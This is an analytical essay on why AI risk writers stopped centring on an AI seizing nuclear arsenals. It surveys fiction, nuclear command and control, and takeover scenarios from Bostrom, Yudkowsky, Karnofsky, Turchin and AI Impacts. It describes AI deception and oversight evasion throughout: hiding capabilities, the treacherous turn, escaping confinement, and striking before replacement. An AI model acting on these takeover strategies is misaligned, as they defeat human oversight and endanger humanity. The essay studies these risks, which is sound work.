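# Why AI risk writers abandoned the seized nuclear arsenal scenario

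## The seized arsenal scenario and what it requires

In the seized arsenal scenario, an artificial intelligence gains control of existing nuclear weapons against its makers' wishes and uses them, or threatens to use them, against humanity. The scenario recurred in Cold War science fiction, and *The Terminator* (1984) gave it the form most people now know. Stories about machines turning on their makers are much older than nuclear weapons, but the Cold War added weapons that were already built, aimed and partly run by computers.

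People who write about the risks of advanced AI today mostly describe catastrophes that don't involve a seized nuclear arsenal. In their scenarios, an AI releases an engineered disease, builds new kinds of weapons, or gains so much influence over companies and governments that nobody can take it back. Some of these writers have explained why the missiles disappeared from their scenarios, but many have not. The older stories differ more than their reputation suggests, and looking at what they contain helps in judging whether the explanations hold and whether "abandoned" is the right word.

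### Three versions of the story

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the President of a future United States of North America gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons. He expects a machine without emotions to be a safer guardian than he is. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet system, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. The two machines exchange scientific theories faster than anyone can follow, and the alarmed governments cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country, and both refuse to intercept the missiles until the leaders restore the connection, which they do. When engineers later try to disable the warheads secretly during routine maintenance, Colossus detonates one of the tampered weapons and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. It then announces that it governs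 the world. Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, keeps this outline. Its Colossus offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead".

John Badham's 1983 film *WarGames* begins with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, respond by replacing the officers with WOPR, a computer that constantly runs war simulations and learns from them. A teenage hacker breaks into WOPR, thinking it belongs to a game company, and starts a game called "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR cannot tell the game from a real war. It fills NORAD's screens with Soviet bombers, submarines and then missiles, and the generals prepare to retaliate. The hacker and his allies persuade them to wait and see whether anything lands, and the targeted bases report that they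 are unharmed. WOPR then tries to launch the missiles itself by finding the launch codes through brute force. It stops only after simulating every war it can devise and finding that nobody wins.

Most of *The Terminator* takes place in Los Angeles in 1984, and the nuclear war is backstory that a soldier from the future tells to the woman he has come to protect. A defence contractor built Skynet for the American military, which trusted it to run everything. Skynet came to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war that killed most of them. Its machines then rounded up survivors for extermination. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and it fires American missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back.

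Two differences matter for everything that follows. Colossus and Skynet never have to break in anywhere, because humans hand each of them its role in advance; the seizure happens at the moment the makers want their weapons back and find they cannot have them. WOPR has the missile officers' seats but lacks the codes, and has to go and get them. The other difference lies in what the weapons are for. Colossus fires few missiles and uses the rest to blackmail governments into obeying it, so that it can rule. Skynet fires in order to exterminate. (WOPR wants neither, and *WarGames* is on the edge of the definition for that reason. Its machine is closer to a dangerous accident than to an enemy.)

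### What stands between a computer and a launch

All three plots take a shortcut through nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on a nuclear launch and orders it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the US system has 250 component systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The think tank paper *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to the system: monitoring the situation, planning, making the decision, directing the forces, and keeping those forces trained and ready.

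In an attack, the chain would run roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it. A warning system combines the data and passes an assessment to the President and military leaders. It draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be enough to start a war. The President confers with advisers. By the Department of Defense's own description, nobody may use a nuclear weapon without the President's explicit authorisation. The President alone holds that authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, and the military advisers must transmit and implement the order whatever they advised. Crews at silos and on bombers and submarines then carry it out.

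Cortino and Murphy call the standard this machinery has to meet "always/never". A launch must always be possible when the President orders one, whatever the conditions, and must never happen without that order or by accident. The two requirements conflict, and the fiction depends on people who care too much about the first. The engineers in *WarGames* automate the silos because human officers had made "always" doubtful. Jones's President makes Colossus's control irreversible because he thinks the country will be safer if nobody can interfere with it. Both try to guarantee that the weapons will fire by removing a person who might have stopped them.

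An AI could enter such a chain at several points. It could corrupt the warning data so that humans order the launch in good faith. It could also forge or steal the authorisation, or take the place of the crews who act on it. WOPR tries all of these during the film, and its first attempt fails because somebody asks the bases whether they are still there, a crude version of the rule about independent sources. Colossus needs none of these methods because it controls the whole chain from the start. Official American policy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make any decision to use a nuclear weapon.

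Each nuclear state also runs its own chain, so an AI with complete control of the American one would have no direct control of the Russian or Pakistani one. In fiction, Colossus gets round this by merging with its Soviet counterpart, and Skynet, in the 1991 version, does so by provoking the other side into firing.

### Four conditions

Behind the plots is a claim about the world, and for that claim to hold, four things have to be true together.

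1. Control: the AI gains command of enough weapons for its purpose.
2. Motive: it has a reason to use them, or to threaten to.
3. Effect: their use, or the threat of it, kills humanity or subdues it.
4. Survival: the AI outlasts the result.

The number of weapons an AI would need depends on its purpose. Colossus forces governments to obey with a handful of launches because they believe it will order more. An AI trying to kill everyone would need far more weapons, and probably either more than one country's arsenal or a way to get other countries to launch theirs.

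The three machines have very different motives. Skynet acts against a threat to itself, and WOPR is trying to win a game. Colossus ends war, which its makers built it to do, but by a method they would never have accepted. It is an early portrayal of what AI risk writers now call a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Colossus bears humanity no ill will and expects people to come to love it.

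The effect condition needs more care, because "catastrophe" covers two outcomes that writers on AI risk often mention together. Extinction is the death of every human. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Even the death of most people or the collapse of civilisation is neither of these, since the survivors might recover and govern themselves again.

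These distinctions separate the stories. At the end of *Colossus* nearly everyone is alive, but if the machine's rule lasts, humanity has still lost control of its future. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and fails. Its nuclear war leaves enough survivors that machines have to hunt them, and in 2029 a human resistance destroys its defence network, so the films' apocalypse ends in neither extinction nor disempowerment.

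Anyone judging the effect condition therefore has to say which outcome they mean, because extinction and rule by nuclear threat require different kinds of evidence. Whether a nuclear war could kill every human depends on warheads, fires, climate and food, and above all on nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if burning cities sent soot into the stratosphere. Rule by nuclear threat is a political question of whether governments would submit to an AI, and keep submitting for generations while engineers looked for a way to disable the weapons. Proof that some people would survive the worst possible exchange would rule out extinction, but it would not show whether blackmail could work.

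Of the scenario's conditions, film-makers pay the least attention to survival, though Karel Čapek had seen the problem decades earlier. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill most of humanity and in doing so lose the secret of making more robots. A computer has a similar problem because it needs electricity, its hardware wears out, and people still carry out the repairs. How much an AI can destroy without disabling itself depends on its self-sufficiency, meaning its ability to keep itself powered and repaired, and replace its hardware, without human workers. Skynet uses automated factories and slave labour. Colossus avoids the problem by keeping its workforce alive, and orders it to build a bigger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film.

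These conditions therefore affect one another. A more thorough attack is more likely to cause extinction, but also more likely to destroy the power grid the AI needs. An AI that foresees this has less reason to launch, so doubts about whether it would survive an attack are also reasons to doubt that it would want to launch one. Blackmail reduces this problem because a successful threat destroys very little, but the AI's plan then depends on keeping the threat credible for as long as it means to rule.

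### Four reasons for leaving the missiles out

There are four reasons for abandoning the scenario that AI risk writers have given or that a reader can test against their texts. Not all of them concern the same condition.

One argument against the scenario, made mainly by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a superintelligence would not need weapons that humans chose to connect to it, because it could make its own. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion. Such an AI would have little motive to seize an arsenal if it could build better weapons. Control of the arsenal also matters less, since an AI with other means is dangerous whether or not it can reach a silo. However, the argument applies only to an AI this capable. Colossus might qualify, since it develops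 theories beyond contemporary science, but WOPR would not, since it has to learn from tic-tac-toe that some games have no winner.

Another is that a nuclear war might not kill everyone. This counts against the effect condition, and only where the feared outcome is extinction.

Launching would also harm the AI by destroying the power stations and factories and killing the people it depends on. For the reason just given, this objection counts first against the AI's survival and second against its motive. The more self-sufficient the AI has become, the weaker the objection is.

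The last reason concerns what readers will infer from the scenario, not whether its four conditions could be met. Readers who picture an AI seizing the missiles may conclude that keeping AI disconnected from weapons solves the problem. A writer could avoid the scenario for this reason while still thinking it possible, or even likely. The worry could also be sound if the scenario were impossible, so evidence about warheads or power grids cannot settle it.

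None of the four, as stated, rules out an AI getting control of the weapons. This is a little surprising, since the "never" half of the military's standard exists to prevent such control. The claim that launch procedures would hold against an AI is a separate one about the strength of particular safeguards in particular countries, and it needs its own evidence.

### What "abandoned" can mean

Writers can abandon a scenario in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence. The clearest case is when a writer raises the idea of an AI taking over a nuclear arsenal and explains why that is the wrong thing to expect. Readers can then quote and check the reason.

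Silent replacement is harder to handle because the author gives no reason for it. The author describes an AI takeover in detail, using a pathogen or some new technology to bring it about, and never mentions existing missiles. The author may have judged the seized arsenal scenario unlikely, found the alternative more vivid, or wanted to avoid sounding like a film. It would be a mistake to use one writer's published argument to explain another writer's silence.

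A writer may instead demote the scenario, listing nuclear weapons alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons as one of several things a hostile AI might use. The writer still considers the route possible but no longer treats it as the main one. Such a text is closer to evidence that the field kept the scenario than that it dropped it.

All three senses of "abandoned" apply only to writers who once believed the scenario, and some never did. Jones and Cameron were telling stories, and later writers who started from a different theory of what an advanced AI would do had no such belief to give up. In these cases, "abandoned" describes a difference between two bodies of writing, even if no one changed their mind.

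Complaints about *The Terminator* need the same caution, because they are often about something other than the arsenal. Stephen Hawking thought advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he objected to the films' picture because he thought the danger lay in competence, not malice. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, has complained that such films do not fit how engineers build AI systems. Either objection could be right without ruling out a seized arsenal. Colossus, for example, has no malice but still uses nuclear weapons to take over the world.

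## Bostrom and Yudkowsky on why a superintelligence would make its own weapons

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the first of the four reasons in 2008, in his book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. Few people working on AI then treated it as a danger to humanity, but he had already co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies that danger. In part of the chapter, he explains how an AI that exists only as software could come to act on the physical world, and his explanation depends on speed.

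Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It does more than 19,000 years of thinking in an ordinary week, so anything it needs from people, such as a signature or a new factory, arrives extremely late by its standards. Such an AI would first seek what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to change the world on a large scale without waiting for people. His main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things by putting individual atoms or molecules in place. Nobody has built the general-purpose machinery he has in mind. If it worked as its advocates hope, each operation would be very fast, and the machines could copy themselves because atoms are identical ready-made parts.

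Yudkowsky describes how an AI with only an internet connection might do this using ordinary commercial services. The AI works out a design, orders the first materials from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks somebody into handling the delivery. The result is crude, but it can make something better, which can in turn make something better still. He imagines all this taking about a week. He says this is only the plan he happened to think of, and that he might think of a better one if he had thousands of years. He compares the AI to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to take control of a whole computer system, and who tries another path whenever one is closed.

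Yudkowsky writes that an AI with this technology "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". Skynet uses robot armies and Colossus uses blackmail, though he names neither machine. He doesn't mention missiles here either, but his argument also applies to them, because his AI would rearrange matter to suit its goals and a warhead can only destroy things.

The AI's motive in this account also differs from Skynet's. It neither hates nor loves people, and drives them extinct because it can use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

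Yudkowsky also gives designers advice that helps to explain why the choice of weapon mattered so little to him. They should imagine that a hostile AI has magic, the way a gun is magic to a wolf, which can't understand how it works or how anyone came to make it. He calls absolute power a conservative assumption in engineering terms. If an AI would hurt people given unlimited power, its design is wrong, and the designers should fix it however much power they expect the AI to have in practice. This is a safety margin, like testing a bridge under more weight than it will ever carry, and a designer could adopt it while doubting that any AI will be so powerful. He himself thought that sharp jumps in machine intelligence were most likely, though he would not give narrow bounds for that estimate.

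### Bostrom's four phases

Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, retold Yudkowsky's route six years later as part of a longer sequence. He observed that only the technical steps require superhuman ability. A human could find somebody gullible on the internet, and a human had thought up the whole plan.

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) lists six "superpowers" that a superintelligence would have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He defines these relative to the abilities of others, so an AI has the technology research superpower, for instance, only if it substantially outdoes the rest of the world's researchers combined. His table of uses for these superpowers includes two ways to gain military force. An AI can hijack military robots through hacking,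 or create its own military force through technology research. He then describes how an AI without rivals might take over the world.

In the first phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, but at first they do most of the work of improving it. The second phase begins when the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI. Each improvement then makes it better at producing the next, and by the end of the phase it is far beyond human ability and has all six superpowers.

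The AI then begins covert preparation, working out a long-term plan and hiding how capable it has become, perhaps by acting docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks them into connecting it to the internet or finds a flaw that lets it out. Once online, it can spread to other machines and raise money, legally or otherwise. It can then act in the physical world by taking over laboratory robots, recruiting human helpers or paying for services. Bostrom adds that the AI won't choose a plan so stupid that people today can see why it must fail. He says this rules out many science fiction stories that end in human victory. An endnote allows that an AI with no better option might knowingly try a plan that will probably fail.

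The last phase starts when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. The AI may begin with a strike that eliminates humanity and any automatic systems that could oppose it. It would use a weapon that it had invented and secretly put in place during the third phase. If the weapon could replicate itself, a microscopic stock might be enough to start with. But an AI that was sure nobody could stop it might kill people only as a side effect of covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities within days or weeks, which would leave them nowhere to live.

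### The remark about human-made weapons

After describing the strike, Bostrom lists ways a superintelligence might gain power without new weapons. It might hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets, bias the flow of information, or succeed by "hacking into human-made weapon systems". But he adds that such scenarios "may be unnecessarily slow" because they depend on human minds and bodies, whereas an AI that built its own infrastructure could use tools that operate at molecular or atomic speed.

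Bostrom's objection is mild. A superintelligence could still take over with stolen weapons, but he expects it to have something faster. In the terms of the previous section, he demotes the scenario. He does not claim that launch procedures would keep the AI out, that survivors would rebuild, or that the AI would destroy itself. He also does not single out nuclear weapons, since the phrase would cover a fleet of drones just as well.

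However, speed is an odd reason to reject missiles. Politics and, to a large extent, markets move at the pace of human minds, but an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. In an endnote to an earlier chapter, Bostrom gives global thermonuclear war as the one widely recognised way the existing world order could end within minutes or hours, so he can hardly have meant that missiles fly too slowly.

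The delay might be the time an AI would need to get control of the weapons, using procedures that several states designed to work through people. Or it might come after the AI has won a nuclear war, when it still has to build whatever its goals require with the tools and workers that are left. The AI in Bostrom's main scenario already has its factories when it strikes, and the same technology that kills its opponents also does the building. Bostrom doesn't say which delay he meant, but the second fits better because he compares hacked weapons with an entire infrastructure.

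Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom gives another reason for preferring new technology, which is that it could make conquest much less destructive. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and could perhaps have used it to impose a world government. Bostrom thinks that even then, conquering the world by nuclear war would have taken an almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human toll. He thinks a country would find a first strike much more tempting if it were so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged.

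The comparison concerns human governments and applies only partly to a misaligned AI. An AI with no regard for people would give no weight to human suffering or moral objections, but it would still have reason to avoid destroying power stations and factories if it had a use for them. A weapon of its own design could leave them intact.

Bostrom gives even less weight to the tools an AI might find available. He lists developments that could help a future AI control the world, including military and civilian drones, automated factories and digital payment systems, but doubts that any of them makes a difference. He argues that a superintelligence's power lies "in its brain, not its hands", and that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get it through the covert phase. If he is right, the number of weapons a superintelligence can reach does not show how dangerous it is.

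### Predicting who wins

Both writers say they don't know how a takeover would happen. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details of his scenario, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any a human could think of. He treats every concrete scenario as a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the AI could achieve its goals. He does predict the outcome. A superintelligence with no rivals would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to serve those goals, unless people had taken effective precautions in advance.

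Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make this the centre of their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people can predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence without being able to predict how it would win. MIRI's online supplement to the chapter on the subject, which shares the chapter's title, *We'd Lose*, lists some of the questions that the chapter answers: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether its technology would have to break the laws of physics, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop. The supplement itself then considers technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. Like the two earlier texts, it focuses mainly on what an AI could invent.

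Chess is the usual illustration. An onlooker can be sure, without predicting a single move, that a beginner will lose to a strong chess program. Anyone who could predict the program's moves would play as well as the program.

The chess illustration has a weakness because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A grandmaster will beat the program if it starts with too few. An AI on a server starts with no army and no factories, against opponents who have both. Whether greater intelligence can make up for that is in dispute, and the chess game can't settle it. Yudkowsky tried to answer this with his route through commercial laboratories, which was meant to show that an AI could gain physical capabilities without already having an army or factories. His case therefore still needs at least one plausible plan, even if nobody should expect the AI to follow it.

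This argument also doesn't rule out the seized arsenal scenario, because if nobody can predict the means, nobody can predict that missiles won't be among them. Ignorance of the AI's plan is a good reason not to present *The Terminator* as a forecast, but it applies equally to nanotechnology. A writer who ranks one weapon above another, as Bostrom does, has to claim some knowledge of what the AI would prefer.

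### Needing and using

If a superintelligence could build decisive weapons of its own, it would not need an existing arsenal. It might use one anyway, just as countries with nuclear weapons still buy rifles.

One reason for an AI to take control of the missiles would be to keep them out of human hands. Governments with nuclear weapons can destroy data centres and factories, including any that the AI depends on. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, considers the related question of whether a state with a superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. IAPS thinks that even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise an arsenal before the rival noticed and acted. A state can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to block the missiles physically could leave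 dozens of working warheads.

This makes arsenals hard for an AI to seize, but it also means an AI would have to treat them as a threat. Making itself safe from an arsenal would be harder than using one for blackmail, as Colossus does, because the AI would have to deal with nearly every warhead rather than a handful.

A nuclear crisis might also help an AI without being its main weapon. MIRI's short answer to *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes a superintelligence that hides its intentions until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. MIRI expects that anything visible it does before then would be meant to sow chaos or distract important people. A false missile warning would do that very well, even if it didn't lead to a launch.

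However, secrecy gives the AI a strong reason to leave nuclear arsenals alone. States guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost any others, and an AI caught tampering with one would lose the secrecy its plan depends on. If it had nearly finished a better weapon, it would be risking that plan for missiles it would soon not need. Once the better weapon was ready, the missiles would matter only if humans could still fire them. So if an AI like the one in Bostrom's chapter could build the better weapon soon, it probably would not use nuclear missiles, at least as its main method of attack.

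### Weaker AIs

Bostrom expects an AI that could not invent decisive technology to wait. In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes what he calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong. Such an AI would leave the missiles alone while it was weak, because a failed attempt to take them would give it away, and it would have something better by the time it could take them safely.

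But waiting makes sense only for an AI that expects to get stronger. If its makers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, or a rival AI is about to overtake it, even a poor chance now may be the best it will ever have.

Bostrom also gives a reason why an AI might accept worse odds than a human leader would. He observes that a state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of having ten times as much. The gamble breaks even on average, but people mind losing what they have more than they value a vast addition to it. An AI might have goals for which twice the resources are twice as good, and it would then take the bet at any chance above ten per cent. If such an AI had little time left, it might try for the missiles even though it expected to fail.

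Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the best-developed case that AIs no cleverer than people could take over. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, summarises Bostrom's argument and then argues that a takeover would not require superintelligence. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do, and asks how many copies its owners could run.

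Karnofsky's estimate depends on such a system needing far more computing power to train than to run. He supposes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. Three hundred million copies is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between five and ten per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines. Karnofsky calls the result a simplified example, and its inputs are guesses from a report that estimated when AI of this kind might arrive. A figure ten times smaller would still mean tens of millions of copies working around the clock.

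By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. His AIs would lack the overwhelming technical lead that Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely on, and he says much more than they do about existing weapons. He expects companies and governments to routinely put AIs in charge of many robots and weapons, perhaps including military drones and aircraft. The AIs would need a "headquarters" where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. From there they might look for ways to take control of human weapons, which he thinks might be possible if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs that were supposed to be helping those people.

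Karnofsky never names nuclear weapons. In his scenario, the AIs use captured equipment but also develop advanced weapons, such as biological ones, and build their own military machines. Unlike Bostrom, he doesn't rank capture and invention. He openly compares the threat to the *Terminator* movies, without the time travel or the human victory.

The post suggests that the AIs' headquarters could become dangerous enough to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries. Nuclear weapons serve that purpose for several small countries, although the post doesn't make the connection. A few stolen warheads could protect a population of human-level AIs while it grew, without any breakthrough in research, provided the AIs could fire them and convince governments that they could. A superintelligence with molecular factories would hardly need that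 protection.

The first reason for dropping the scenario is therefore weaker for less capable AIs. More generally, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* argues that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of an AI's power. Turchin has separately described how an AI could reach nuclear weapons through a captured state, and RAND has listed the capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction. A writer who thinks only about the most powerful AIs will see little role for missiles, and Yudkowsky had a reason for thinking mostly about those AIs. He argued that a safety strategy built for slow-growing AI could fail completely if one AI suddenly pulled ahead, while a strategy built for sudden growth would still leave people better off if growth turned out to be slow. His argument concerns where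 to spend effort and does not imply that weaker AIs are harmless.

### How fast new technology could arrive

This argument assumes that a superintelligence could turn designs into working machines very quickly, which nobody has shown. Sceptics about nanotechnology point out that the published research comes from many laboratories with different equipment, and may not contain enough information for even a perfect reader to simulate how a new machine would behave. The AI would then have to run experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. It may also have to build a long series of intermediate machines first, each requiring a lot of physical work.

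The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to a more basic step, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. His review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter. Bostrom observes that a modest growth in brain size gave humans command of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger growth that came before humans had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence may be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

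Bostrom concedes part of this in an endnote, writing that a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to laboratory equipment where design and modelling can't replace physical experiments. The main text partly answers the problem, since his AI can take over automated laboratories or pay people to do the work, but having the equipment would not make slow experiments faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of technology in a related argument that superintelligence can be built. According to a Lawfare review of their book, they point to aeroplanes, rockets and nuclear weapons, which people once thought unattainable although physics permitted them. They could give the same reply to critics who call an AI's inventions impossible. It is a fair reply to someone who thinks those inventions can never exist, but it doesn't show how long they would take to develop.

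The history of nuclear weapons counts against expecting a superintelligence to make new weapons quickly. Physicists understood in principle how a fission bomb could work several years before they had one. Much of the delay came from making the uranium and plutonium, which took enormous plants and more than 100,000 workers, and faster thinking would have shortened only some of that work. The best reply is that an AI would pick a technology without this bottleneck. Yudkowsky chose self-copying molecular machines for that reason, because a tiny initial supply could multiply and do the remaining work. No one yet knows whether such machines are possible, or whether an AI could design them with few experiments.

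If an AI can't invent decisive weapons quickly, it will have to use what people have already built, and nuclear missiles are among the most destructive of those weapons. Doubting nanotechnology makes a superintelligence less frightening overall, but it also removes Bostrom's reason for ranking hacked weapons below new ones. A reader who finds both the molecular factories and the stolen missiles far-fetched therefore needs another argument against the missiles.

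## Turchin and AI Impacts on why launching would be difficult and self-defeating

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin notes that many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are both unlikely, and so find it hard to take seriously a danger that requires both. He therefore imagines a world where neither is possible and concludes that an AI could still kill everyone, using robots, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. He also gives a practical reason to doubt that events would go as they do in *Colossus* or *The Terminator*.

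An AI with ordinary robots would lack the secrecy and speed of Yudkowsky's molecular machines. People could see a robot factory being built and bomb it. The AI would also need constant electricity, which people can live without, and it would run in a few data centres that its enemies could attack from the air, sabotage or cut off.

### A country first, then its missiles

In Turchin's scenario, an AI first gains power in one country with human help, perhaps by advising a puppet who wins elections, running a system of electronic government, or arranging a military coup. Turchin thinks people are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, as in the Skynet or Colossus scenario, because nuclear forces are conservative, dislike risk and will fear a hack. But he adds that an AI that has taken over a country will get access to its nuclear weapons.

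He offers no evidence about any particular country's forces, but his point is reasonable. Officials who worry about hackers have a strong reason not to hand over the weapons the way officials in fiction do. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, adds in its commentary that nuclear arsenals may resist interference by an advanced AI partly because the weapons and their launch systems are fairly unsophisticated. The first bombs contained no computing equipment to hack.

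Caution and simple machinery do little to prevent a launch once the AI controls the government. In the American system, a launch order from a President who does whatever an AI advises would be as valid as any other. Gaining that influence would take great political skill, but the AI would not have to defeat the launch system.

Turchin also argues that an AI able to take over one country could not easily take over all the others in the same way, because governments differ. A secret adviser might work in North Korea, while the United States would require a puppet who can win elections, and it would be hard to make such different operations succeed at the same time. The AI would therefore control one country for a while and face the arsenals of the others. Rival AIs may use the delay to take over countries of their own.

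During this period the AI builds robots that build more robots. Turchin expects many of them to be humanoid, because they would have to operate machinery designed for people. He names chip factories as the main difficulty and guesses that the work might take about a year. That seems very optimistic, given that the robot economy in his scenario must also grow to roughly the size of the world economy, in secret and probably underground. He admits that hiding it could be difficult.

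The AI begins killing people in the last stage, when it releases many engineered diseases at once and uses drones to spread them so widely that closing borders would not help. It uses nuclear weapons in a surprise attack on anything other countries could retaliate with and on hardened bunkers where people might shelter. Swarms of drones then hunt the survivors.

Turchin's scenario still involves a seized arsenal, but the AI launches only after a political takeover and an industrial build-up, and diseases kill most of the victims. This order makes the plan more coherent, since an AI that launched at the start would destroy the factories it needed for its robots. It also makes the choice of country important, because a captured North Korea would have far too few warheads to disarm the United States or Russia.

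Turchin's central claim is that the AI needs a robot infrastructure that can run without people. Without one, he writes, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people, but it could not go on ruling a world with no people in it.

### What an AI needs people for

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future effects of AI, bases its argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* on this dependence. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. The post responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone dropped dead in something like today's society, the AI would probably have doomed itself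 too.

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. A data centre draws power from a grid, and people run the power stations that supply it. Many parts of the grid can break, and other people make the replacements. An AI could save power by shutting down most of its copies, but the equipment would keep ageing.

The chips would fail later. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the processors that run most large AI systems, last about five to seven years. Forum commenters have replied that well-cooled, well-kept chips might last for decades, which would give the AI more time, but it would still eventually have to make new ones.

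Making new chips takes many steps. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the work AIs would have to do with robots instead of people: mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing buildings and power plants for the finished chips. A few companies dominate several stages of the existing supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) singles out ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for making and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms for the memory that AI processors use. A company at one stage can't simply take over the work of another stage, so losing one company could hold up the rest.

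Much of the knowledge involved isn't written down either. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found it difficult to copy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a magazine debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and thinks a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* goes further and thinks an AI could probably recover any human skill if it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle objects as well as people can.

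AI Impacts accepts that an AI might learn all this, but says it could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them. If it acted without testing them, its future would depend on having made no mistakes about something it had never done. If it did practise, people could notice. It would be much easier to spot an AI manufacturing semiconductors or running its own grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals.

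The weakness in this argument is that the AI may not have to practise in secret. It could pretend to share its makers' goals while they built robots for it. *One does not simply replace the humans* considers this possibility, but stresses how long it would take to connect every step from silicon mining to final assembly. Chip companies already have commercial reasons to automate. If they openly give AI the work, they will test its skills themselves, and people will see a busy automated factory as good business.

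### What a nuclear war would do to the hardware

AI Impacts considers an attack that kills everyone and leaves the buildings standing. A nuclear war would be worse for the AI because it would destroy machines as well as people, and it might leave many survivors with strong reason to destroy the remaining machines.

Blast and fire would do the most obvious damage. An AI could spare the factories and power stations it needed, but it could not control where other countries fired back. Chip production depends on specialised plants in several countries, so damage in one region could stop it everywhere. Power stations that survived might still be useless without power lines, substations or fuel deliveries.

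Nuclear explosions at high altitude can also damage electronics over a wide area by producing an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden voltages in wires. Vermeer (2025) examines the effect in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* because a government might consider using it against an AI. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could permanently damage small components connected to it.

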